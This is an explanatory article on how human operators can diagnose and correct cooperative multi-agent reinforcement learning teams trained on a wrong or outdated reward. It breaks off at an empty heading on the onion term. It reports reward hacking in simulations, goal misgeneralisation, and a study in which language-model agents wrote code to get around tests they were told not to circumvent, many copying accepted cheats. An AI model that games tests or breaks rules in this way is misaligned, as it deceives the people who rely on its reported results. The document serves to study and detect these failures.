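# Human steering of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning when the reward is wrong or the goal changes

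## What a cooperative team learns and where a person can intervene

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL), several agents act together and learn from the same reward. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control among its typical uses.

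The team learns to collect its reward, whatever that reward measures. The people responsible for the team may then find that the reward leaves out something important, or their goal may have changed since training began. Steering is what a person, called the operator, does in response. The operator doesn't need to know any machine learning.

The running example is a simulated wildfire from *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025), in which three aircraft fly over a burning island surrounded by water. Each flies at constant speed and controls only how it steers and whether it drops the water it carries. The default rewards are up to 5 points for each burning tree an aircraft puts out, up to 1 for each healthy tree it wets, 1 for picking up water, and 10 when the whole fire is out. The penalties are 50 points when the fire gets close to the village, 100 when an aircraft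 leaves the map, and 0.01 for every step the fire burns. Siedler and Gemp record these rewards separately for each aircraft; adding them into one team score makes the task fully cooperative.

### The formal model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by its parts, which map onto the wildfire like this:

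- The agents are the three aircraft.
- A state $s$ is everything true of the island at one moment, including the wind and humidity, which no aircraft can sense.
- Each agent $i$ has a set of actions. The choices of all three at one step form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- The transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ gives the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It covers both the flying and the spread of the fire.
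- The reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ returns one number for the whole team.
- Each agent has a set of possible observations, and an observation function gives their probabilities after each step. An aircraft gets eight numbers (its position and heading, whether it holds water, where the nearest tree is and whether that tree burns) and a 42-by-42-pixel colour picture of the ground.
- The horizon $H$ is the length of an episode, here 3,000 steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

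Since an aircraft never sees the full state, it usually helps to remember. Agent $i$'s local policy maps its history $h_i$ of past actions and observations to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all the local policies. Training tries to make the expected collective return as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

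Siedler and Gemp set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 300 steps away counts about 5 per cent as much as the same reward now. Anything $R$ leaves out has no effect on $J$.

Even a small problem has too many possible joint policies for anyone to review. With two actions, two possible observations and four steps, an agent can meet 15 different histories, which gives it $2^{15}$, or 32,768, deterministic policies. Three such agents have about 35 trillion joint policies, and in Amato's general formula the count grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. The algorithm settles on one joint policy that scores well, and the operator sees only that one, though many others might have scored the same.

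### How the team learns

The simplest option is to let every agent learn alone. In independent Q-learning, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ of the return that follows if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its best next action:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(h_i',a')-Q_i(h_i,a_i)\right]$$

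where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The trouble is that the teammates are learning too, so the same action by the same aircraft brings different results early and late in training. Credit assignment, working out which agent's actions caused a team result, is also hard. The wildfire simulation pays its 10 points for a dead fire whether or not the aircraft helped to put it out.

The most common answer is centralised training with decentralised execution. Agents share information while they learn, and afterwards each acts on its own observations. Value decomposition does this by learning one value for the whole team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, and building it from a part for each agent. VDN (value decomposition networks) simply adds the parts:

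$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that also takes in the state, under one condition, that the team value never falls when an agent's own value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n;s),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

Because of that condition, if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action also has the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. VDN is a special case of QMIX (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026, *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Both methods keep learning from a replay buffer of stored experience, which holds 5,000 episodes in that paper's set-up. Each stored step carries the reward that applied at the time, which causes problems if someone changes the reward partway through training.

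Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates an advantage $A$ for each action, meaning how much better things went than the agent's average from that point. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximising

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}$$

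The clipping keeps each update small. At the wildfire setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops rewarding a change once it has made a good action 20 per cent more likely. PPO learns from recent experience rather than a long buffer of old episodes. Siedler and Gemp give all three aircraft one shared policy and pool their experience into a single update, so what happens to one aircraft changes the behaviour of all three.

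PPO has two common team versions. MAPPO adds a central value function that uses information from the whole team during training, often with a shared policy, while IPPO trains each agent independently. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a simulated cooking game and found that IPPO often did better where the cooks had to coordinate closely. They suggest this was because IPPO agents interfered less with each other's training, but they did not isolate the cause.

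### Conventions

Suppose two aircraft each have to choose between a northern and a southern fire. Splitting up earns the team 10, and doubling up on either fire earns 4. There are two equally good plans: the first aircraft goes north and the second south, or the other way round. Each is a convention, a way of coordinating from which no agent gains by departing alone. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, which for a team with one shared return means that for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

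$$J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ge J(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the others.

A convention can be a poor one. If both aircraft toss a coin, the team averages 7, and neither can raise that average while the other keeps tossing. A team can also fail by mixing two perfect plans. Yuan and colleagues point out that agents that decide separately may pick actions from different optimal joint actions. For example, if each aircraft takes "north" from a different plan, both end up at the northern fire.

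VDN cannot represent the payoffs of even this small game. The values of the two split plans would have to add up to 20 and those of the two doubled-up plans to 8, but both totals are sums of the same four numbers. QMIX's condition also rules out these payoffs. Such a learner can get the values right for only some of the joint actions, probably those it tries most, so chance early in training may strongly affect which convention it learns.

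Correcting a single agent can temporarily make matters worse. If the operator sends the northern aircraft south, the score drops from 10 to 4 until its partner moves. People can also have good reasons to prefer one convention even when others earn the same reward. For example, the ground crew in the north may have radio contact with only one of the aircraft. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats steering as the choice of a preferred equilibrium from several that all reach the highest task score.

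### A wrong reward and a changed goal

Siedler and Gemp want a person in the loop because the reward may be misspecified and because the goals may change later. These two problems are easy to confuse because in both cases the operator sees a team doing something unwanted.

A reward is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from the true objective, which is what the people responsible want, whether or not anybody wrote it down. If $J_R$ is the return under the written reward and $J_*$ the value under the true objective, then there are two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_R(\pi)>J_R(\pi')$ but $J_*(\pi)<J_*(\pi')$. Such a reward is easy to produce. Siedler and Gemp wanted the aircraft in their experiments to concentrate on burning trees, so they raised that reward to as much as 1,000 per tree and set the village penalty to zero. This was reasonable for testing learning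 speed, but for a fire chief the reward would be misspecified, since a team that saves forty trees on an empty hillside would outscore one that saves thirty-nine trees and the village. Reward hacking occurs when a team raises its specified reward while doing worse on the true objective.

A goal shift is a change in the true objective after someone has set the reward or trained the team. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes a simple experiment, without results, in which a team trains for 300,000 steps to "maximize speed". Its operators then announce that safety comes first, and the new target is 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. For example, a reckless team might score 10 for speed and 2 for safety, and a careful team 6 and 8. The reckless team wins under the old reward, 10 to 6, but loses under the new one, 4.4 to 7.4.

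After a goal shift, much of what the team learned is still useful. The aircraft can still fly and find water, and their old scores accurately measured how well they did the old job. But if the reward was misspecified from the start, a rising score is only weak evidence that the team is getting better at anything the operator cares about.

In a third kind of problem, the reward is right but the team cannot learn from it. Wang and colleagues study this problem with simulated cooks, who get a reward of 200 for delivering the correct salad and lose 50 for a wrong delivery, with little feedback before that. Human help here speeds up learning towards a goal that the reward already captures. Papers on human guidance often describe this in the same language as fixing a bad reward, which is much harder.

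### Where a person can act

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set out the ways a person can intervene with a single agent. They treat the agent and its environment as black boxes and let a person alter what passes between them: the states the agent sees, the actions it sends out and the rewards it gets back. Their experiments used a program in place of the person, because a real person would have slowed training too much. With a team, there is also the question of who works with whom, and some newer networks let the operator inspect the agents' internal workings.

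| Place | What the person changes | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The numbers the agents learn from | Yes | Only if training resumes |
| Actions | What an agent does at a given step | Yes | Yes, while the override lasts |
| Information or instruction | An input to the policy | The team has to practise with it | Yes |
| Internal concepts | A readable quantity inside the network | The designer has to build it in | Yes |
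| Grouping | Which agents act as a unit | Possible, though the agents can form groups without help | Yes |

The reward $R$ affects the agents only while they learn. Once training stops, an aircraft acts on its observations, and editing $R$ no longer changes its behavior. Wang and colleagues therefore pause training at intervals, show a person recordings of the team, and turn the person's comments into extra reward terms, at most five times in a run.

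Overriding an agent's actions changes its behavior immediately. In the wildfire study, a language model turned instructions into steering commands that replaced an aircraft's own for up to 300 steps. The instructions came from simple rules or from a language model playing the human. Because the overrides happened during training, the policy update included data from the overridden flights. With learning switched off, an aircraft would return to its previous behavior as soon as the commands stopped.

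An agent can respond to an instruction only if its policy has an input for it. In *ICCO*, Yano, Shibata and colleagues (2025) gave three simulated robots randomly sampled waypoints as instruction vectors during training. After training, a language model translated sentences such as "Move to Center" into the same kind of vector. A coordinating policy that sees the whole field adapts the instruction for each robot, so that a robot close to an intruder can deal with it before complying.

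Intervening through concepts takes even more forethought. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a network express its decision in human-readable quantities. The agents in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) play a simulated game of tag, and their concepts include which opponent to pursue and whether that opponent is within range. A person could redirect the chase by overwriting the target. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses overwriting more for diagnosis, to check whether a team has learned to coordinate at all and to identify agents that contribute nothing.

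Regrouping agents requires the least effort from the operator at any one moment. In Hu, Shi and colleagues' *HARP* (2024), the agents are units in the strategy game StarCraft II, and they sort themselves into groups during training with no human involved. After deployment, the system prompts a person for a better grouping when its value estimates vary more than they recently have, both within and between groups.

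### Whether the original reward is right

Steering methods often assume, in at least one component, that the original task reward is correct, so every method is worth checking for this assumption.

Wang and colleagues raise the weight of a new reward term if the team then does better on the original reward, and lower it otherwise. This protects the team from bad advice when the original reward is sound. If the original reward is wrong, the same rule hinders the operator's attempts to correct it. For example, if a fire chief's comment sends aircraft to the village, some trees would burn, the original reward would fall, and the method would lower the weight of the term based on that comment. Hu and colleagues use a similar filter, a learned critic that compares the person's grouping with the current one. The critic's values come from the task reward, so a grouping that serves some other purpose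 may be rejected.

Other methods assume more openly that the task reward is correct. Liu and colleagues add a secondary goal to the task goal and look for an equilibrium that is still optimal for the task. This suits an operator choosing between conventions but is little use to one who thinks the task score is wrong. Potential-based shaping adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a fixed function of the state, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It can therefore help a team learn from a correct reward but cannot repair a wrong one. Yano and colleagues add a reward for following instructions to the task reward, and training balances the two. This is sensible when an instruction is vague or out of date, but less suitable when the operator gave the instruction because the task reward was wrong.

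The effect of an override depends on whether the team is still learning. If training has ended, the aircraft goes where the operator sends it, regardless of the reward. During training, PPO still uses the existing reward to evaluate the imposed actions. An aircraft ordered to guard a village worth zero points will collect less reward than it would have by chasing trees, so the next update will tend to make guarding less likely.

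## Finding out whether the reward, the coordination or the goal is at fault

An operator who sees a team doing something unwanted has to work out what to repair. New reward terms won't help agents that never learned to work together, and if the reward is wrong, more training may make the behaviour worse. The operator can tell most of these cases apart with fairly little effort by scoring recorded episodes under the specified reward, having a person judge the same episodes, and looking at where the scores and the person's judgements disagree.

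### Judging the same episodes twice

The check has four steps:

1. Record varied episodes, all starting from the same range of conditions. The set should include the trained team, earlier versions of it and, if possible, a team that follows a simple script.
2. Calculate the collective return of each episode.
3. Ask the operator to rank the episodes, or to pick the better of two, without seeing the returns.
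4. Compare the two rankings and rewatch the episodes on which they differ.

Variety matters because a fully trained team may do nearly the same thing every time, which leaves nothing to rank. The scripted team also gives the operator some idea of what counts as a high return.

| Return | Operator's judgement | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Poor | Misspecified reward or goal shift | Would the same episodes have looked good when someone wrote the reward? |
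| Low | Poor | Failed learning or failed coordination | Does each agent do well with competent partners? |
| High | Good result, unwanted way of cooperating | Wrong convention | Does the preferred arrangement score as high? |
| Low | Good | Misspecified reward | Which reward term pulls the score down? |

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It takes every pair of episodes that the person compared and counts the pairs on which the reward and the person agree ($P$) and disagree ($Q$). It also counts the pairs that only the reward ties ($X_0$) and those that only the person ties ($Y_0$):

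$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

A coefficient of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a wildfire reward counts only the trees saved, and the fire chief watches and ranks four episodes. In episode A, the team saves forty trees but the village burns. The team saves the village and thirty-nine trees in B, the village and twenty trees in C, and nothing in D. The reward ranks the episodes A, B, C, D, and the chief ranks them B, C, A, D. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the coefficient because it suggests what is wrong with the reward. Both disagreements involve episode A, where the team saved trees but lost the village, so the reward probably lacks a term for the village.

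Single episodes can mislead when outcomes depend partly on chance. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Nearly everyone would rank the three outcomes in that order. But a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, even though many people would prefer to stay parked. The operator should therefore judge batches of episodes from the same team as well as single recordings. The batches also need to be large, because if the village burns in one episode out of fifty, a batch of twenty will contain no such episode about two times in three.

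Adding potential-based shaping to the reward doesn't change the coefficient, as long as all the episodes share the same distribution of starting states. The proof is for infinitely long episodes, but with the discount factor used for the wildfire, the leftover term after 3,000 steps is negligible.

There is some evidence that the coefficient helps people. In the 2025 study, eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for a small simulated task. With the coefficient, they picked one that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another group of eleven the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw the returns of the recorded episodes, and six of the eleven also saw the coefficient. Agents trained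 on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts, against 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both studies used single agents, and the participants were specialists, whereas an operator may know no machine learning.

The check also relies on the person's judgement, and people can misread a recording. One robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and was wrongly rewarded for this under a reward learned from human feedback. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight where several annotators, or several independently trained value estimates, disagree about it. She reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents in simulated single-agent tasks,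 with programs in place of human annotators. The method assumes that a reward's error grows with disagreement. This seems doubtful for many hand-written rewards, because people can agree on a car's average speed even when average speed is the wrong thing to reward.

### Telling similar causes apart

An operator can use old judgements to tell a misspecified reward from a changed goal. If somebody compared episodes when the team was first trained, the operator can calculate the coefficient on those comparisons and again on new ones. A high value on the old comparisons and a low value on the new ones suggest that the goal has changed. If both values are low, the reward was probably wrong from the start. Without old comparisons, the operator has to rely on written requirements or on memory, and memory is likely to be biased towards what the operator wants now.

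A low return can mean that the agents lack skill or that they can't combine their skills. To find out which, the operator can put one trained aircraft among scripted partners that behave sensibly. If the aircraft then finds water and puts out burning trees, it has learned its own job and the problem is coordination. If it still flies in circles, it needs more or better training.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a reward must both let the agent learn efficiently and match what its designers intend, and that these requirements often conflict. The effect of editing a reward is also hard to predict, because its terms compete and add up over time. An operator who adds a reward term to speed up learning should therefore repeat the whole comparison afterwards.

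A wrong convention is easier to confirm. The operator scripts the preferred arrangement, for example by having the first aircraft always take the northern fire, and compares its return with that of the learned convention. If the returns match, the reward favors neither, and the operator only has to select the preferred convention. If the preferred arrangement scores lower, the reward is misspecified.

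### How rarely a reward is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the return under the specified reward and $J_2$ is the value under the true objective, this is the same condition that makes a reward misspecified.

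In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom also leaves out the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because no change of plan can raise that reward and lower the true value.

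Even this reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, because a policy with a higher score can then have a lower true value. If the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic half the time, its average score and true value are both 0.5. If it always cleans just the kitchen, it scores 0 but the true value is 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a specified reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected return is linear. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

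$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each reward function therefore defines one direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small policy change increases one reward and decreases the other.

The theorem holds even if the operator considers only policies that score well, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, though, there is always some unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. The operator's own reward may not be one of these, but if the set is small, the operator can check by comparing every pair of policies. Twenty trained teams, for example, make only 190 pairs.

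Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a hackable reward is very strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because an agent could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a dishwashing agent is unlikely to discover such a policy. An agent also won't necessarily hack a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues proved their theorem for a single agent that sees the full state. The proof also covers a team under one central controller, because the team's joint action can count as a single action. Agents acting on their own observations have fewer joint policies available, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to them.

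By this standard nearly every written reward is misspecified, so the operator needs a less demanding test. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed one in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from an ordinary reference policy, under which the specified reward and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. In the form given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the specified reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it, $\pi_R^{\text{opt}}$, does worse on the true objective than the reference policy did:

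$$J_*(\pi_R^{\text{opt}})<J_*(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

An operator can approximate this by keeping recordings of an earlier, acceptable version of the team and asking whether the newest version is better or worse.

### The car that would not merge

The best-known traffic example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which simulates cars joining a motorway from a slip road. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the automated ones. The paper's illustration of the merge shows one automated car, and in a separate bottleneck simulation the policy controls between one and four. This is not cooperative MARL, because a single policy controls all the automated cars, but the reward is an average over all the cars and has the same weakness as a team score.

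The true objective was to keep the average journey time short without much acceleration, but the specified reward used average speed in place of journey time. Small neural networks learned to merge the automated car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to brake.

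A made-up example shows why this is useful. Suppose five cars each have 6 kilometres to cover. If all five travel at 20 metres per second, their average speed is 20 and each journey takes 300 seconds. If four travel at 30 while the fifth stands still, the average speed is 24. Those four arrive after 200 seconds, but if the fifth waits ten minutes before setting off at 30, it takes 800. The average journey is then 320 seconds, which is longer than in the first case even though the average speed looked better.

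Pan and colleagues tested nine misspecified rewards across traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With five of them, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. They sorted the flaws into three types, all of which occur in traffic. The reward may give too little weight to a real concern, such as the emissions caused by acceleration. It may measure the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of journey time. It may also cover too small an area, such as the motorway but not the local streets.

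Four of the five failures appeared suddenly as the networks grew, so finding no failure in a small version of a team is weak evidence that a larger one will not fail. "Larger" is relative, since the trusted policy for the merging case had one hidden layer of four units. The two rewards were positively correlated overall in most of the cases where hacking occurred, though not in the merging case, so a good overall correlation does not rule out hacking. The correlation was weaker in trained agents than in agents early in training, which is a reason to use recent recordings.

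They also tested whether software could spot the problem without a person. Their detectors compared each new policy's action probabilities with those of the trusted policy. On a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 is perfect, the three main detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent on the merging case. Scores on another task ranged from 45 to 88 per cent, and no detector was reliable throughout. On this evidence, human judgement of the recordings is still hard to replace.

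Sometimes the fault is in the simulator. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, where the reward favoured surviving without shooting, some agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. Fixing the bug makes more sense there than adding a penalty for standing still. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes gaming a training signal from breaking constraints that developers believed the environment enforced. It collects 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly recounted by the researchers involved. These illustrate the variety of failures but can't be used to estimate their frequency.

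### A right reward and a wrong lesson

Recordings from training can show no problem with the reward or the coordination, and the team may still fail later. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent trained on a game that rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it equally well by aiming for the coin or for the end of the level.

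This shows up in the four-step check as skilful behaviour with a low return, but only if the recordings include new conditions. The operator should therefore change one condition at a time. If the village was always on the northern shore during training, moving it will show whether the aircraft protect the village or just the northern shore.

Varied training does not always prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in randomly generated grid worlds to maximise their average reward, and they still misgeneralised, probably because situations that distinguish two goals barely affect the average when they are rare. Training that focused on the situations where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable result reduced misgeneralisation but did not eliminate it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement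 Learning* (2026) compared over 100 training pipelines, testing each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether an agent's training history can predict what it will pursue.

All of this work concerns single agents. Teams may have another version of this problem, because each agent's teammates are part of its training conditions. For example, an aircraft might learn to go wherever its partner isn't, when the operator wanted it to go to the unattended fire. Both rules give the same result until the partner breaks down, and then the learned rule can send the aircraft anywhere. Testing with a missing or unfamiliar teammate would reveal the difference.

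### What a team score can hide

In a sum or average, gains for several members can outweigh any loss to one. In the invented example, the average speed rises even though one car stops and the lowest speed falls from 20 to 0. The operator should therefore look at each member's outcome as well as the total.

Other ways of combining results have different weaknesses. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language models by cooperative MARL and rewards a team if at least one member finds the correct answer. A successful team receives $1-0.25c$, where $c$ is the fraction of its text allowance that it used, and a failing team receives 0. The paper rejects a sum because larger teams would score higher just for being larger, and an average because agents would solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Failing teams aren't penalized for the text they use because one that used its whole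 allowance would then score −0.25, while one that gave up at once would score 0, so a team that rarely succeeds would learn to give up. The weakness of this reward is that a team with one capable member can score well even if the other members are useless, and the score won't reveal it.

Credit is also hard to assign after an episode. Replaying the episode without one agent and measuring how far the score drops can understate that agent's contribution if another agent could do the same job. Suppose two aircraft both go to the northern fire and earn 4 points, which either could have earned alone. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both seem useless, although removing both would lose all 4 points.

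The choice of reward can make this worse. *COSAC* (2026) trained teams to answer multiple-choice questions under several rewards. One reward is the share of agents that answer correctly. Another is the share that choose the most common answer, or 0 if that answer is wrong. If two of five agents are right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the first reward is 0.4 and the second is 0, so the two correct agents get no sign that they did better. The paper's method for separating the agents' contributions had its largest lead under this second reward, though the experiment used only ten questions.

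Agents can also exploit a flaw together. Pan and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek simulation by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which the designers had set no penalty for leaving the play area, and the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. That game had opposing sides, whereas *s³* and *COSAC* are recent work on trained cooperative teams, but they offer only design arguments and learning curves here and do not measure reward hacking.

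The wildfire rewards could lead the aircraft to cooperate in prolonging the fire. Suppose one aircraft keeps the fire away from the village while the other two let it spread elsewhere and put out burning trees for up to 5 points each. Even if all three receive the penalty of 0.01 per step, a thousand extra steps of fire would take only 30 points from the team, which six trees at the full 5 points would offset. Someone watching a single aircraft would see it guarding the village or fighting the fire, and would have to watch the whole team to notice that none of them is trying to put the fire out completely.

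### Rule-breaking in teams of language models

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports experiments on whether AI agents cheat more in teams. Each agent was a language model with a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the tests works like a specified reward, and obeying the ban on workarounds is part of the true objective.

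When agents worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of their submissions. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33 per cent) broke the rule. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions that the lone agents had not seen, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a further experiment, lone agents who received this sentence broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence did so in 4 of 68.

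Vaid formed these teams by prompting released models with fixed weights. The models weren't trained together by cooperative MARL, so the percentages can't predict what a trained team would do. The experiment is more useful as a warning about diagnosis. Comparing a team with a lone agent provides evidence about teamwork only if both have the same instructions, information and reward.

Seeing a teammate cheat successfully did have a large effect in later rounds. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the file still cheated. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted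 cheat.

In a trained team, an exploit can spread without any agent observing what another does. If one wildfire aircraft finds a way to score without fighting the fire, the next update to the shared policy makes all three aircraft more likely to try it.

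## Turning an operator's comments into new rewards

An operator who has watched the recordings may know what the team is doing wrong but be unable to write a reward function that corrects it. M3HF, which Wang and colleagues tested on simulated cooks, uses a language model to turn the operator's comments into reward terms.

### From a comment to a reward term

Training runs in stretches called generations, each about 5,000 episodes long. Between generations, the following happens:

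1. Training pauses and the software records some episodes of the current team.
2. A person watches the recordings and comments on them in ordinary language.
3. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) splits the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for everyone.
4. For each agent, the model picks a reward template and fills in the agents and objects that the comment mentions.
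5. The new term joins that agent's pool of rewards, which at first holds only the original reward. Training resumes on a weighted sum of the pool.

In the paper's example, a person comments that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The model picks the distance template and produces

$$R_{\text{new}}=-\lVert \text{position of Agent 1}-\text{position of onion}\rVert$$

so Agent 1 loses one point per step for every cell between it and the onion. The other cooks get no such term, so from here on the agents no longer learn from exactly the same reward.

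A mistake in the third step would send the wrong chef to do the task. The example treats the red chef as Agent 1, but the prompt in the paper's appendix describes Agent 1 as green and Agent 2 as rose. Nobody checks the new reward term against the comment before training resumes, so the person would notice a mix-up only in the next recordings, 5,000 episodes later.

The model is also limited to the quantities that the simulation supplies. Here, these are 32 numbers giving the positions of the cooks and objects, the state of each vegetable and the current order. The model could turn "stop crowding each other" into a distance between cooks, but it could not reward careful handling of a knife, because none of the numbers describe that.

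The main templates are simple, and each has an obvious way to go wrong:

| Template | What it rewards | What an agent might learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Being close to a chosen object | To stay beside the object without using it |
| Action | Taking a chosen action | To repeat the action when it serves no purpose |
| Status | An object being in a chosen condition | To leave the object in that condition |
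| Time | Finishing early | To rush, or to end the episode some other way |

*The End of Reward Engineering* recommends templates as a safeguard, because a language model that writes rewards freely can produce some that look plausible but encourage dangerous behaviour. Templates limit the form of the reward, but a reward that fits a template can still encourage the wrong behaviour.

### How much each comment counts

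If agent $i$ has $M$ terms in its pool, with the original reward first and the newest comment last, it trains on

$$\hat R_i(s,a)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{i,m}R_{i,m}(s,a)$$

The newest term starts with a weight of $1/M$. Older terms then shrink according to their age,

$$w_{i,m}\leftarrow w_{i,m}\,\alpha^{M-m},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

and the software rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Finally, it compares the team's scores on the original reward before and after training with the new term, and adjusts the newest weight by a small amount $\beta$:

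$$w_{i,M}\leftarrow\begin{cases}w_{i,M}+\beta & \text{if the original score rose}\\ \max(0,\,w_{i,M}-\beta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues don't give values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so suppose they are 0.9 and 0.05. After the first comment, the original reward's weight falls from 1 to 0.9, and the new term's weight starts at 0.5. Rescaling changes these weights to 0.64 and 0.36. The comparison then raises the new term's weight to 0.41 or lowers it to 0.31.

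The original reward is the oldest term, so it shrinks fastest. With these values, and ignoring $\beta$, its weight falls to 0.21 after four comments. The agents train less and less on the original reward, but the software still uses it to evaluate every new comment.

A weight of 0.21 also doesn't give a term 21 per cent of the influence, because the terms are on different scales. A correct salad earns 200 points once, whereas a cook who stays three cells from the onion for a full 200-step episode loses 600.

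### How the onion term could backfire

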